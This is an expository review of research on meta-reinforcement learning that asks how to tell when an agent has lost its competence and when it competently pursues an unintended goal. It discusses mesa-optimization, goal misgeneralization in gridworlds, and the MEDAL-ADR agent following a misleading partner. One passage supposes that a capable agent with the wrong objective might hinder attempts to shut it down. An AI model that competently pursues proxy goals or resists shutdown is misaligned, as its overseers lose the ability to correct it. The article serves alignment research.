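# Telling Capability Failures from Goal Failures in Meta-Learned Agents

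## Learned learners and the two ways they can fail

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on many related tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. The trained model, called a meta-learner, adapts to an unfamiliar task from what it observes there, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A meta-learner may do badly on a task unlike those it was trained on for two different reasons, and a poor score alone doesn't show which one applies. Its ability to adapt may have broken down, or it may still be adapting competently but pursuing a goal that its designers never intended and that happened to go with good scores in training.

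Most of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to increase those rewards. This process is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the leading systems at the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the gap to the lack of a good prior, meaning the expectations about what tasks are likely to be like that a person brings to a new game and an untrained network lacks.

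### The outer loop and the inner loop

Duan and colleagues proposed learning the prior through training. In the same month, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described nearly the same design. Both groups used a recurrent neural network, which has a memory because it passes a set of internal activations, called its hidden state, from each time step to the next.

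To train the agent, experimenters fix a task distribution, which is a range of tasks and how often each one comes up. They draw one task and let the agent play it for several episodes in a row, a series that Duan and colleagues call a trial. At every step the network receives the current state of the environment, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial, and the experimenters clear it before they draw the next task. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward of the whole trial.

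Because the whole trial counts, information gathered early helps the agent earn more reward later, so training comes to favour exploration although nobody has programmed it in. If only the current episode counted, an agent would gain little by exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as two speeds of learning. A slow outer loop changes the weights once every so many episodes, while a fast inner loop runs throughout in the hidden state. Once training is over, only the inner loop still runs.

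The two-armed bandit is the simplest place to watch an inner loop. The player chooses between two slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the player does not know. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 of these games, drawing both probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for each game and holding them constant for its 100 pulls.

In an invented game, arm A pays with probability 0.3 and arm B with probability 0.8. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of an arm's probability of paying is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), so both estimates start at 0.50.

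| Pull | Arm | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A lucky first pull keeps the player on A. The second pull brings A level with B, and the player switches because it can learn more from the untried arm. B then stays ahead even after a loss, and the player stays with it for the other 94 pulls. The usual measure of such play is regret, the sum over all pulls of the best arm's expected reward minus that of the chosen arm. Here each of the two pulls of A adds 0.5, for a regret of 1, compared with 50 for a player who never left A.

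A trained network can play this way with no change to its weights. It need not store these particular estimates, but its hidden state must hold information that serves the same purpose. Suppose the experimenters clear the hidden state and swap the arms. The same weights will lead the network to settle on A, because they encode a way of arriving at a preference, not the preference for B itself.

Wang and colleagues tested their network on 300 new games with the learning rate set to zero, so its weights could not change. It achieved lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but higher regret than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of problem. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, play fell to chance. In this design, reward drives the changes to the weights during training, and during play it is evidence about which task the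 agent is in. Removing the reward input isolates the second role.

In another of their experiments, an agent gave up immediate reward to get information. One of eleven arms was a hidden target that gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. The eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the target. A first pull on it yielded 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other arm. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the target.

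Duan and colleagues also got good results with 10 arms and 100 pulls, where their network collected 83.5 on average against 82.8 for the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate games played by the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance. So the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had failed to find it.

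### When the tasks change

An inner loop fitted to one range of tasks in training may work poorly on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model is trained in and those it is tested or used in, and Wang and colleagues measured its effects. They trained some agents on bandits with linked arms, whose two probabilities always summed to 1, so that a loss on one arm suggests the other is more likely to give a reward. These agents learned to use the link and did better on linked bandits than agents trained on independent arms, but they did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms. Not every shift hurt performance, since agents trained on linked arms with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 still did well on the harder pairing of 0.4 and 0.6. Agents trained only on the harder pairing did poorly on the other bandits.

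Researchers first demonstrated these on small problems. They now often speak of in-context reinforcement learning, where "context" means the record of observations, actions and rewards that the fixed network takes as input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the early agents did well only on tasks close to those of training. One hypothesis it mentions is that such an agent only identifies the familiar task most like the new one and then acts as if it were that task. Later agents generalize further. Some can handle bandits designed so that the strategy best suited to training does badly. Why the newer agents can do this was still an open problem when the survey appeared.

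### Is there a second optimizer inside?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for the idea that training might produce a learner with aims of its own. In the paper, an optimizer is a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective. If the model it produces is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that performed well.

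The definition concerns a system's internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle well, but its human designer did the searching, not the cap. When the internal workings are unknown, Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the behavioural objective, for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect mesa-optimizers when tasks are varied. Suppose training has P units of optimization to divide among N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training a network to do x units of search itself at runtime uses f(x) of those units, so each situation receives (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks but x stays the same. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, in particular that no two situations can share a policy. But meta-learning deliberately trains with a large N,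 so if the argument holds anywhere, it should hold there.

Researchers came to disagree about whether RL²-type agents are mesa-optimizers. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) argued that whenever a network with memory is trained by reinforcement on a series of related tasks, the learning algorithm that trains it gives rise to a second one, which runs in the network's activations. They suggested that the brain works this way, with dopamine training the prefrontal cortex. Some AI safety researchers took the result as evidence that mesa-optimization arises easily.

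Critics replied that the result followed from elementary theory. In a bandit problem the payout probabilities are hidden, so any policy that does well must base its next choice on past rewards. A network trained until it does well will have such a policy, much as a network trained to play Pong will respond to the position of the ball. This can be called learning, but it is not evidence that the weights encode a search.

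The critics are right on that narrow point, because a network that searches and one that merely responds would both improve with frozen weights. One 2016 result from Wang and colleagues bears more closely on search. In their two-step task, each of two opening moves usually led to its own second stage but sometimes to the other's, and one stage was far more rewarding. When a reward follows one of the rare crossings, an agent acting on simple habit repeats the opening move that preceded it. An agent that takes the task's structure into account switches to the other move, which is more likely to lead back to the same stage, and the trained agent did this. But Wang and colleagues cautioned that the pattern has other interpretations. Hubinger and colleagues, who discussed the systems in both 2016 papers as close to producing mesa-optimization, also thought it would be hard to establish whether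 any given model qualifies.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argued that reinforcement learning normally meets the conditions for an inner learner. Agents usually observe things that correlate with reward and with their own past actions. Many have memory, and those without it can sometimes store information in the environment. Even a single maze amounts to a distribution of tasks if the starting point varies. If so, almost every agent does inner learning, and the term no longer distinguishes a special class. The post conceded that inner learning is not dangerous in itself and that the concern is agents that learn to plan, but described the evidence for such agents as still weak.

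Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define "learning" and "search", and we can work on diagnosis without resolving it. A network with no internal search can still behave in a new situation as though it had a definite aim, and we can ask whether its designers intended that aim.

### Robustness in two dimensions

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and during training every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. In new mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door, or it may navigate every maze without error and arrive at the red object. Hubinger and colleagues add in a footnote that it may instead fail to generalize at all.

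*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note by a member of the same group, generalizes that contrast. It proposes splitting robustness, the extent to which a system keeps working outside its training conditions, into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". An agent that breaks in a new setting fails on the capabilities axis, while one that competently achieves something other than the base objective keeps its capabilities but fails on alignment. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, and on that scale both agents score low.

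Treating robustness as a single scale hides the fact that greater robustness can make matters worse. Capabilities that hold up in new situations are welcome only if the objective holds up too. Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, people might prefer an agent that is totally confused to one that competently pursues the wrong objective, because a capable agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

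The single scale can be measured by subtracting the agent's score on the base objective outside training conditions from its score within them. Mikulik acknowledged that neither of the two new axes had an obvious measure of its own, and he offered the picture as an intuitive framing. A commenter on the note proposed measuring capability by inferring from the agent's behaviour in the new setting what reward it seems to be pursuing, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. More steps would indicate a more competent original agent.

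It can be hard to infer from an agent's behavior which kind of failure has occurred. In a later exchange under *2-D Robustness*, one participant described a clear case of capability failure, in which a robot that plans by search does poorly in new surroundings because the search problem has become too hard. People wrote the robot's reward function by hand, so its goal is not in doubt. But an observer who watched only its movements and assumed that it planned perfectly would infer a different reward, one that its clumsy path happened to maximize, and so would mistake incompetence for a strange goal. The same participant thought it would be going too far to conclude that the two can never be told apart, since people often distinguish them using further information, including experiments on the system. That seems right, though it leaves open which information would be enough.

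Nobody writes down the inner objective of a learned learner, so even a modest lapse could be a failure of capability or of goal. Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze and the target in the same place both times. In 91.7 per cent of new small mazes, its second route was no longer than its first. In larger mazes the figure dropped to 71.4 per cent, probably, they thought, because the agent had not learned to act optimally there. Occasionally, even in a small maze, the agent found the target in the first episode and then explored again in the second. Duan and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, and they are very likely right. A rival explanation, invented for this report, is that training had rewarded exploration so often that the agent now explored for its own sake, even though it remembered where the target was. Both explanations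 predict the same wandering path and the same lower score, so the path and score alone can't show which kind of failure this is.

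## How goal misgeneralization has been defined

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls the two kinds of failure capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization, and separates them informally by whether the policy (a rule for choosing actions) still acts competently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. That description would also cover a robot that jams in a narrow corridor because it wrongly learned that all corridors are wide, though most researchers would call that a capability failure.

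Neither formulation includes a test. Two papers from 2022 propose tests based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### Agents and devices

Dennett observed that we can explain the same object in more than one way. Under the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. We adopt whichever stance is more useful for that object.

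Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this contrast into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimizes. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A neural network that plays Go is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

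Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their definition on this calculation. An observer records a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in the test environment, and computes how probable it is under each kind of description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

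In the first line, R runs over a set of candidate reward functions, such as "reach the coin" or "reach the right-hand wall". The prior η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives to each candidate before seeing any behaviour, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. In the second line, d runs over a set of devices, policies with no objective attached. The prior η_dev(d) is the weight the observer gives to each device, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that running it would produce τ. Each sum is a mixture, an average of the predictions weighted by their priors.

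Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the test environment. The first condition excludes policies that succeed, and the second is meant to exclude those that no longer act coherently.

The device likelihood follows from running the policy, but computing the agent likelihood requires a model of how agents behave. A popular model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so trajectories with higher reward are more likely but mistakes remain possible. Another option is to train agents on each candidate reward and observe their behavior, but Langosco and colleagues consider this to require too much computation in practice.

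The same quantities show which objective the policy seems to pursue. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an objective, given that the system is an agent, is

η_agt(R | τ) = p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R) / p_agt(τ)

In an example with invented numbers, an observer considers only "go to where the goal used to be" and "go to where the goal is now", and thinks them equally likely. If the trajectory has probability 0.02 under the first and 0.0001 under the second, the posterior probability of the first is 0.02 / 0.0201, or 99.5 per cent.

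### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted four kinds of behaviour instead of training policies, so they knew the right answer in advance. In the ordinary case, the goal was in its usual place and the policy took the shortest path to it from a random start. For goal misgeneralization, they moved the goal, and the policy took the shortest path to the old location. A robust policy took the shortest path to the goal wherever it was.

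The capability failure imitated a policy that had memorized a single route from one starting square. From any other start, it moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorized route, which it then followed to the goal.

Each candidate objective was to reach a particular square, and all objectives had equal weight. The model agent took a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over every ε from 0 to 1. The devices were equally weighted lookup tables that chose a move based on the type of cell in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). Orseau, who had joined the project, ran the calculation.

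| Behaviour | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Reported probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, the posterior is

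P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

where A and D are the figures in the agent and device columns. For goal misgeneralization, A − D is −15.9. The agent mixture therefore made the trajectory about eight million times as probable as the device mixture did, and the posterior is nearly 1. For the capability failure, A − D is 3, which gives 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The reported figure of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

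The robust policy also counts as an agent, and only the reward condition separates it from the misgeneralizing one. The capability failure counts as a device, meaning only that no listed objective explained the behaviour. The devices did not predict it well either. Guessing each of 50 moves at random among four directions gives a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, and neither mixture did better than that. The margin was also small, so an observer who began 95 per cent confident that the system was an agent would still be about 58 per cent confident afterwards.

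The check shows that the calculation can sort clear cases on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For their agents trained in games such as CoinRun, they considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy explained the behaviour.

### Capable of the intended task

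In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, not only to reinforcement learning, and they also added a condition. They say goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

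Shah and colleagues took their definition of "consistent with a goal" from the intentional stance. A model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of performing a task if the model performs that task well in the setting in question, without further tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally.

Under one provisional definition, a model is "capable" of a task in a setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. They might tune it by methods such as rewriting the prompt or training it further on a small amount of data.

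The idea comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the programming model Codex. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could otherwise produce, and the gap grew with model size. To say that Codex was capable of better code, the researchers needed a definition of capability that did not depend on the model's actual output. They counted a model as capable of a task if prompting, light training or direct changes to the model could get it to do the task by drawing on latent capabilities rather than adding new ones. They also accepted, as indirect evidence, success at a second task that requires the ability to do the first.

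The condition about latent capabilities is hard to apply because it relies on the distinction the test is meant to draw. Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the tuning with learning from scratch, but they give no threshold for how quick the tuning must be.

Their simplest illustration is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight using weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night, which it learns from her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expensive flights, stops and night flights. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. Both sets of weights explain her past choices perfectly, because she always took a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. The assistant therefore picks an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime flight when both are non-stop.

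This counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition. Shah and colleagues take "quick tuning" to mean changing the three weights directly. By that standard, the assistant is capable of choosing as Alice would, or of choosing the most expensive flight, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. But it isn't capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

For their examples, Shah and colleagues set three requirements:

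1. The model behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, with no further training in between.
2. It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
3. There is some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the optimum there, so that observers can attribute a goal to it.

The second requirement is weaker than the definition. An agent that skilfully follows a misleading partner around obstacles meets the requirement because it can clearly still navigate, but this doesn't establish that light tuning would get the agent to do what its designers intended.

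### Where the definitions disagree

Shah and colleagues presented their extra condition as a refinement. If a model could not pursue the intended goal even with tuning, they would call this a capability failure. An invented case shows what the condition changes. Experimenters train an agent to find a red ball among balls of other colours, but during training the red ball is always in the north corner. The agent's camera records colour, but the first layers of its network have come to discard it. When the experimenters move the red ball, the agent still walks smoothly to the north corner from every starting point. Teaching it to use colour would take as much training as a new network would need.

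This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, as long as "reach the north corner" is among the candidate objectives. The reward is low, and assuming that the agent seeks the corner predicts its paths far better than assuming that it simply reacts to walls. It is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agent cannot be quickly tuned to find the red ball. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agent lacks a skill that the intended task requires and uses the skills it has to reach the wrong place.

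In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more recent formal definition, which classifies this case as Langosco and colleagues do. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it acts optimally for the training objective on the training distributions, and then on new distributions acts optimally for some other objective while doing very badly on the original one. The definition has no tuning condition, so an agent that finds the ball optimally in training and takes optimal routes to the corner in the test qualifies, whether or not it could learn to see colour.

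The more useful verdict depends on what we want to know. To repair the agent, we need to know whether it meets the tuning condition, because changing the objective alone would not help an agent that cannot detect the right ball. If we only want to predict what the agent will do next, "it goes to the north corner" is the better prediction whether or not it meets that condition.

A second invented case shows a different problem. An agent shares a grid with a partner that is always directly above, below, left or right of it. For 20 steps the agent moves toward the partner, five times in each direction. We could list this behaviour as an objective, "reach the partner", or as a device, "step toward the partner". Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require us to choose. If following the partner counts as a non-trivial task, the agent performs it well, and its behaviour is consistent with that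 goal. Under the other definition, the verdict depends on which objectives and devices the observer has listed and how they are weighted.

In Orseau and colleagues' formulas, when there is one best move at each of the 20 steps and the agent always takes it, averaging (1 − ε)^20 over all values of ε gives 1/21. If "reach the partner" is one of four equally weighted objectives, the agent mixture comes to about 1/84, since the other three objectives add almost nothing.

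Suppose first that the devices are lookup tables from the partner's direction to a move. Under a uniform prior, each direction that occurs five times, always followed by the same move, contributes a factor of 3! × 5! / 8!, or 1/56. Four such directions give 1/56⁴, about one in ten million. But the observer could also include the rule "step toward the partner" as a single device, with half of the total device weight and the same allowance for errors as the agent. The device mixture then comes to about 1/42.

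| Objectives | Devices | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, including "reach the partner" | Lookup tables only | 4.4 | 16.1 | 0.99999 |
| 4, including "reach the partner" | Lookup tables and the ready-made rule | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| 401, including "reach the partner" | Lookup tables and the ready-made rule | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.005 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. In the first, the lookup tables have to learn each direction separately, so they need more evidence than an objective that covers every direction. In the second, the ready-made rule removes that disadvantage. In the third, the observer divides the same total weight among candidate objectives for each of 400 squares and for the partner, so each objective starts out less probable. If the observer listed only fixed squares as objectives, no single one would explain the pursuit of a moving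 partner.

Orseau and colleagues found the same sensitivity. One system went most of the way to a magenta balloon, then turned and went to a green one. Their mixture of agents can include a switching prior, which allows for occasional changes of goal. With this prior, the agent mixture had a negative log-likelihood of 30.3, compared with 64.5 for devices, so the system counted as an agent. The agent figure rose to 92.1 without the prior, and the system looked more like a device. Langosco and colleagues did not use the switching prior, so their version would tend to misclassify a policy that competently pursued one wrong goal and then another.

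Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's behaviour can never supply the prior needed to infer its goal. Every system that produces outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy maximizes it. To decide which goals are meaningful, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

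Under the mixture definition, the zero reward fits purposeful behavior poorly. It makes all four moves equally good, so the model agent spreads its probability over all of them, and 20 steps toward the partner get a negative log-likelihood of 30.8, compared with 3.0 under "reach the partner". An objective tailored to the record, such as a reward for making exactly those 20 moves, is a harder problem because it fits as well as "reach the partner" and only the prior can count against it. Orseau and colleagues propose giving less weight to objectives with longer descriptions. In one version they double the length penalty for objectives, because an agent's description length doesn't include its planning, while devices must encode every response. They offer the doubling only as an example of how to compensate, and a different factor could change how borderline cases are classified.

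"Arbitrary" may still be too strong a word for the clear cases. In the gridworld, an observer would have had to start with odds of about eight million to one against agency to reject the verdict of goal misgeneralization. But in the partner example, a reasonable-looking change to the list of devices can shift the odds by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Nobody has written down the range of possible inner rules for a meta-learned agent, so researchers should report the lists and weights along with the verdict, and check whether the verdict holds under other sensible choices.

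### Monster Gridworld and partial misgeneralization

The definitions all give a yes-or-no answer, but behaviour can fall between the intended goal and the wrong one. Shah and colleagues showed this with Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

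Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, and all were tested on episodes of 200. Monsters are nearly always on the grid during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes seldom saw the grid without them. During the test, agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which shields were useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields anyway and collected fewer apples as a result. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

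Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would all have done well in the short episodes. It runs from preferring shields to apples only when monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring shields. The agents trained on 25 steps fell in between. They collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps, but they still collected some apples.

We can explain this without assuming any change in the agent's abilities, since it can still reach both kinds of object. But its goal is hard to name. We could say that it values a shield at some fraction of an apple, and choose the fraction to match what it collected. A goal fitted this way will describe the behaviour well, but the fit is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. The evidence would be stronger if the same fraction predicted what the agent did on new grids with different numbers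 of apples and shields.

Monster Gridworld also shows why agents can keep a wrong goal even when training provides some evidence against it. Friedl and colleagues prove that misgeneralization is possible when two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training and the training method does not favor any of the agents that act optimally there. But Shah and colleagues point out that their agents had information that could distinguish the goals, since they earned reward for the apples they ate and never for picking up a shield. In short episodes, the agents' preference for shields reduced their reward too little for training to remove it.

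Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level of a game non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than a fixed amount C below the best possible true score. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Suppose that scores are scaled from 0 to 1 and that training accepts any policy within ε of the best average score. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level loses at most α on average, so training may accept it if α is no greater than ε.

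If α = 0.02, ε = 0.03 and C = 0.5, the proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.02 in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing after deployment, such a policy can lose more than 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy, not how often it will.

For some tasks, researchers can measure the degree of misgeneralization directly. Shah and colleagues did so in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees appear more slowly when few are left. The intended behaviour is to chop sustainably. They measured an agent's affinity for trees as

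affinity = (agent's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

in short tests where felled trees grew back at once. An affinity of 0 means that the agent chops no more than a random policy would, and 1 means that it chops as fast as a policy that always goes for trees. Early in training, the agent had a noticeable affinity even when only one to three trees remained, and it cleared most of its environments completely. Much later, its affinity was near zero with up to six trees left and rose sharply at seven. A single label of "misgeneralized" for the early agent would hide how strong its preference was and how many trees had to be left before chopping became the right thing to do.

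## Skill at a task and skill at adapting to one

Both definitions require the agent to still be competent, and competence in a meta-learner involves two abilities. Task skill is the ability to carry out the actions a task needs, such as walking through a maze without hitting the walls. Adaptation skill is the ability to find out what the current task requires and change behaviour accordingly, such as learning where the target is in a given maze and going straight back to it next time.

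An agent can keep its skill at performing a task but lose its skill at adapting to one. In a two-armed bandit, the agent only has to choose between two arms, which leaves little room for error in execution, so clumsy play was not why Wang and colleagues' agents did badly on unfamiliar bandits. In a three-dimensional world, an agent might run, jump and steer perfectly while learning nothing about the task, and an observer who saw only its movement would call it competent.

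An agent may also have had very little adaptation skill from the start. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that some meta-learners only recognize which familiar task they are in. Such an agent's adaptation skill never extended beyond the training tasks, so failing on an unfamiliar task doesn't mean that the skill has broken down.

MEDAL-ADR, an agent trained at DeepMind, is the best-documented case for testing this distinction. Shah and colleagues use it as their leading example of goal misgeneralization, and unlike most of their examples, it wasn't designed to show the problem.

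### Spheres in a hidden order

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent in a simulated world of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. A player earns points by visiting the spheres in a cyclic order, which changes from episode to episode and is not given to the agent. The first sphere a player visits always gives +1. After that, the correct next sphere gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the player continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. The network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so the agent can observe its penalties during play.

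With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, because it doesn't matter where the circuit starts. The game accepts one order and its reverse, so the chance of guessing correctly is 2/(n − 1)!. With four spheres this is 2/6, or one in three. With five, the number MEDAL-ADR trained on, it is 2/24, or one in twelve.

A systematic search for the correct order need not take long, although a blind guess will usually be wrong. If we ignore direction, five spheres allow 12 circuits, and any two spheres are neighbours in 6 of them. Moving from the first sphere to any other therefore rules out half the circuits, whether the agent receives a reward or a penalty. An agent that remembered these results could work out the order within a few visits.

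Training offered an easier way to learn the order. A scripted partner, the expert bot, walked the circuit in the correct order while the agent watched. At each step the bot had a small chance of vanishing or reappearing, which meant between 2 and 40 changes in an average episode of 1,800 steps. The agent could keep scoring while the bot was away only if it remembered the route.

The network had a recurrent memory for this purpose. Training also included an auxiliary loss, an error signal separate from the reward, which trained the network to predict the partner's position relative to itself. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to spheres, not for following the partner. Agents trained without the auxiliary loss treated the partner as noise and scored zero.

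MEDAL-ADR stands for these ingredients (memory, expert, dropout and attention loss) plus automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of training worlds as the agent improves. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), a revised account by the same team, describes the approach as memory-based meta-learning, in the tradition of the 2016 agents.

### Learning from a good partner

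The agent adapts well when its partner is a reliable bot. It follows the bot around a world it has never seen and repeats the route for several stretches of 900 steps after the bot leaves. It can also learn from recordings of a human player, although it trained only with bots.

Bhoopchand and colleagues checked that the agent was learning from its partner bot. Both directions around the circuit earn the same reward, so they varied which direction the bot demonstrated. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

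Researchers also added random noise to the bot's movements, which the agent had never met in training. The agent could still pick out and remember the route with up to 30 per cent noise, and could follow the bot successfully while it was present with up to 50 per cent. The agent therefore tolerates clumsy movement from a bot heading for the right spheres, which is very different from dealing with a precise bot that heads for the wrong ones.

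These results show that the agent can adapt in one way, by learning a route from a demonstration, but not that it can learn the order from its own rewards and penalties. It would need to do this if its partner were misleading.

### Flipped observations and misleading partners

Shah and colleagues contrasted two failures of the trained agent. In one test, they flipped its observations vertically, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They classified this as a capability failure. The agent clearly lost task skill, but we can't tell whether it also lost adaptation skill, because an agent that can't move properly can't show what it has learned.

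The other test replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to an incorrect next sphere and that stayed for the whole episode. Ideally, the agent would follow the bot at first, notice the penalty at the second sphere and start to explore. Instead, the agent kept following it and losing points, though it still steered around obstacles without difficulty.

Shah and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each type of partner, using five spheres in worlds 32 metres across. The agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it, but scored far below a random policy when paired with the anti-expert. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in an episode.

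On flat, open ground of the same size, a skilful follower could score roughly −21.5 in a five-sphere game. Bhoopchand and colleagues' expert bot averaged 23.5 points there, and an agent that made as many visits but got every one after the first wrong would score 1 − 22.5. Obstacles would reduce the number of visits and therefore the loss. Task skill lowers the agent's score here because an agent that moves better reaches more wrong spheres.

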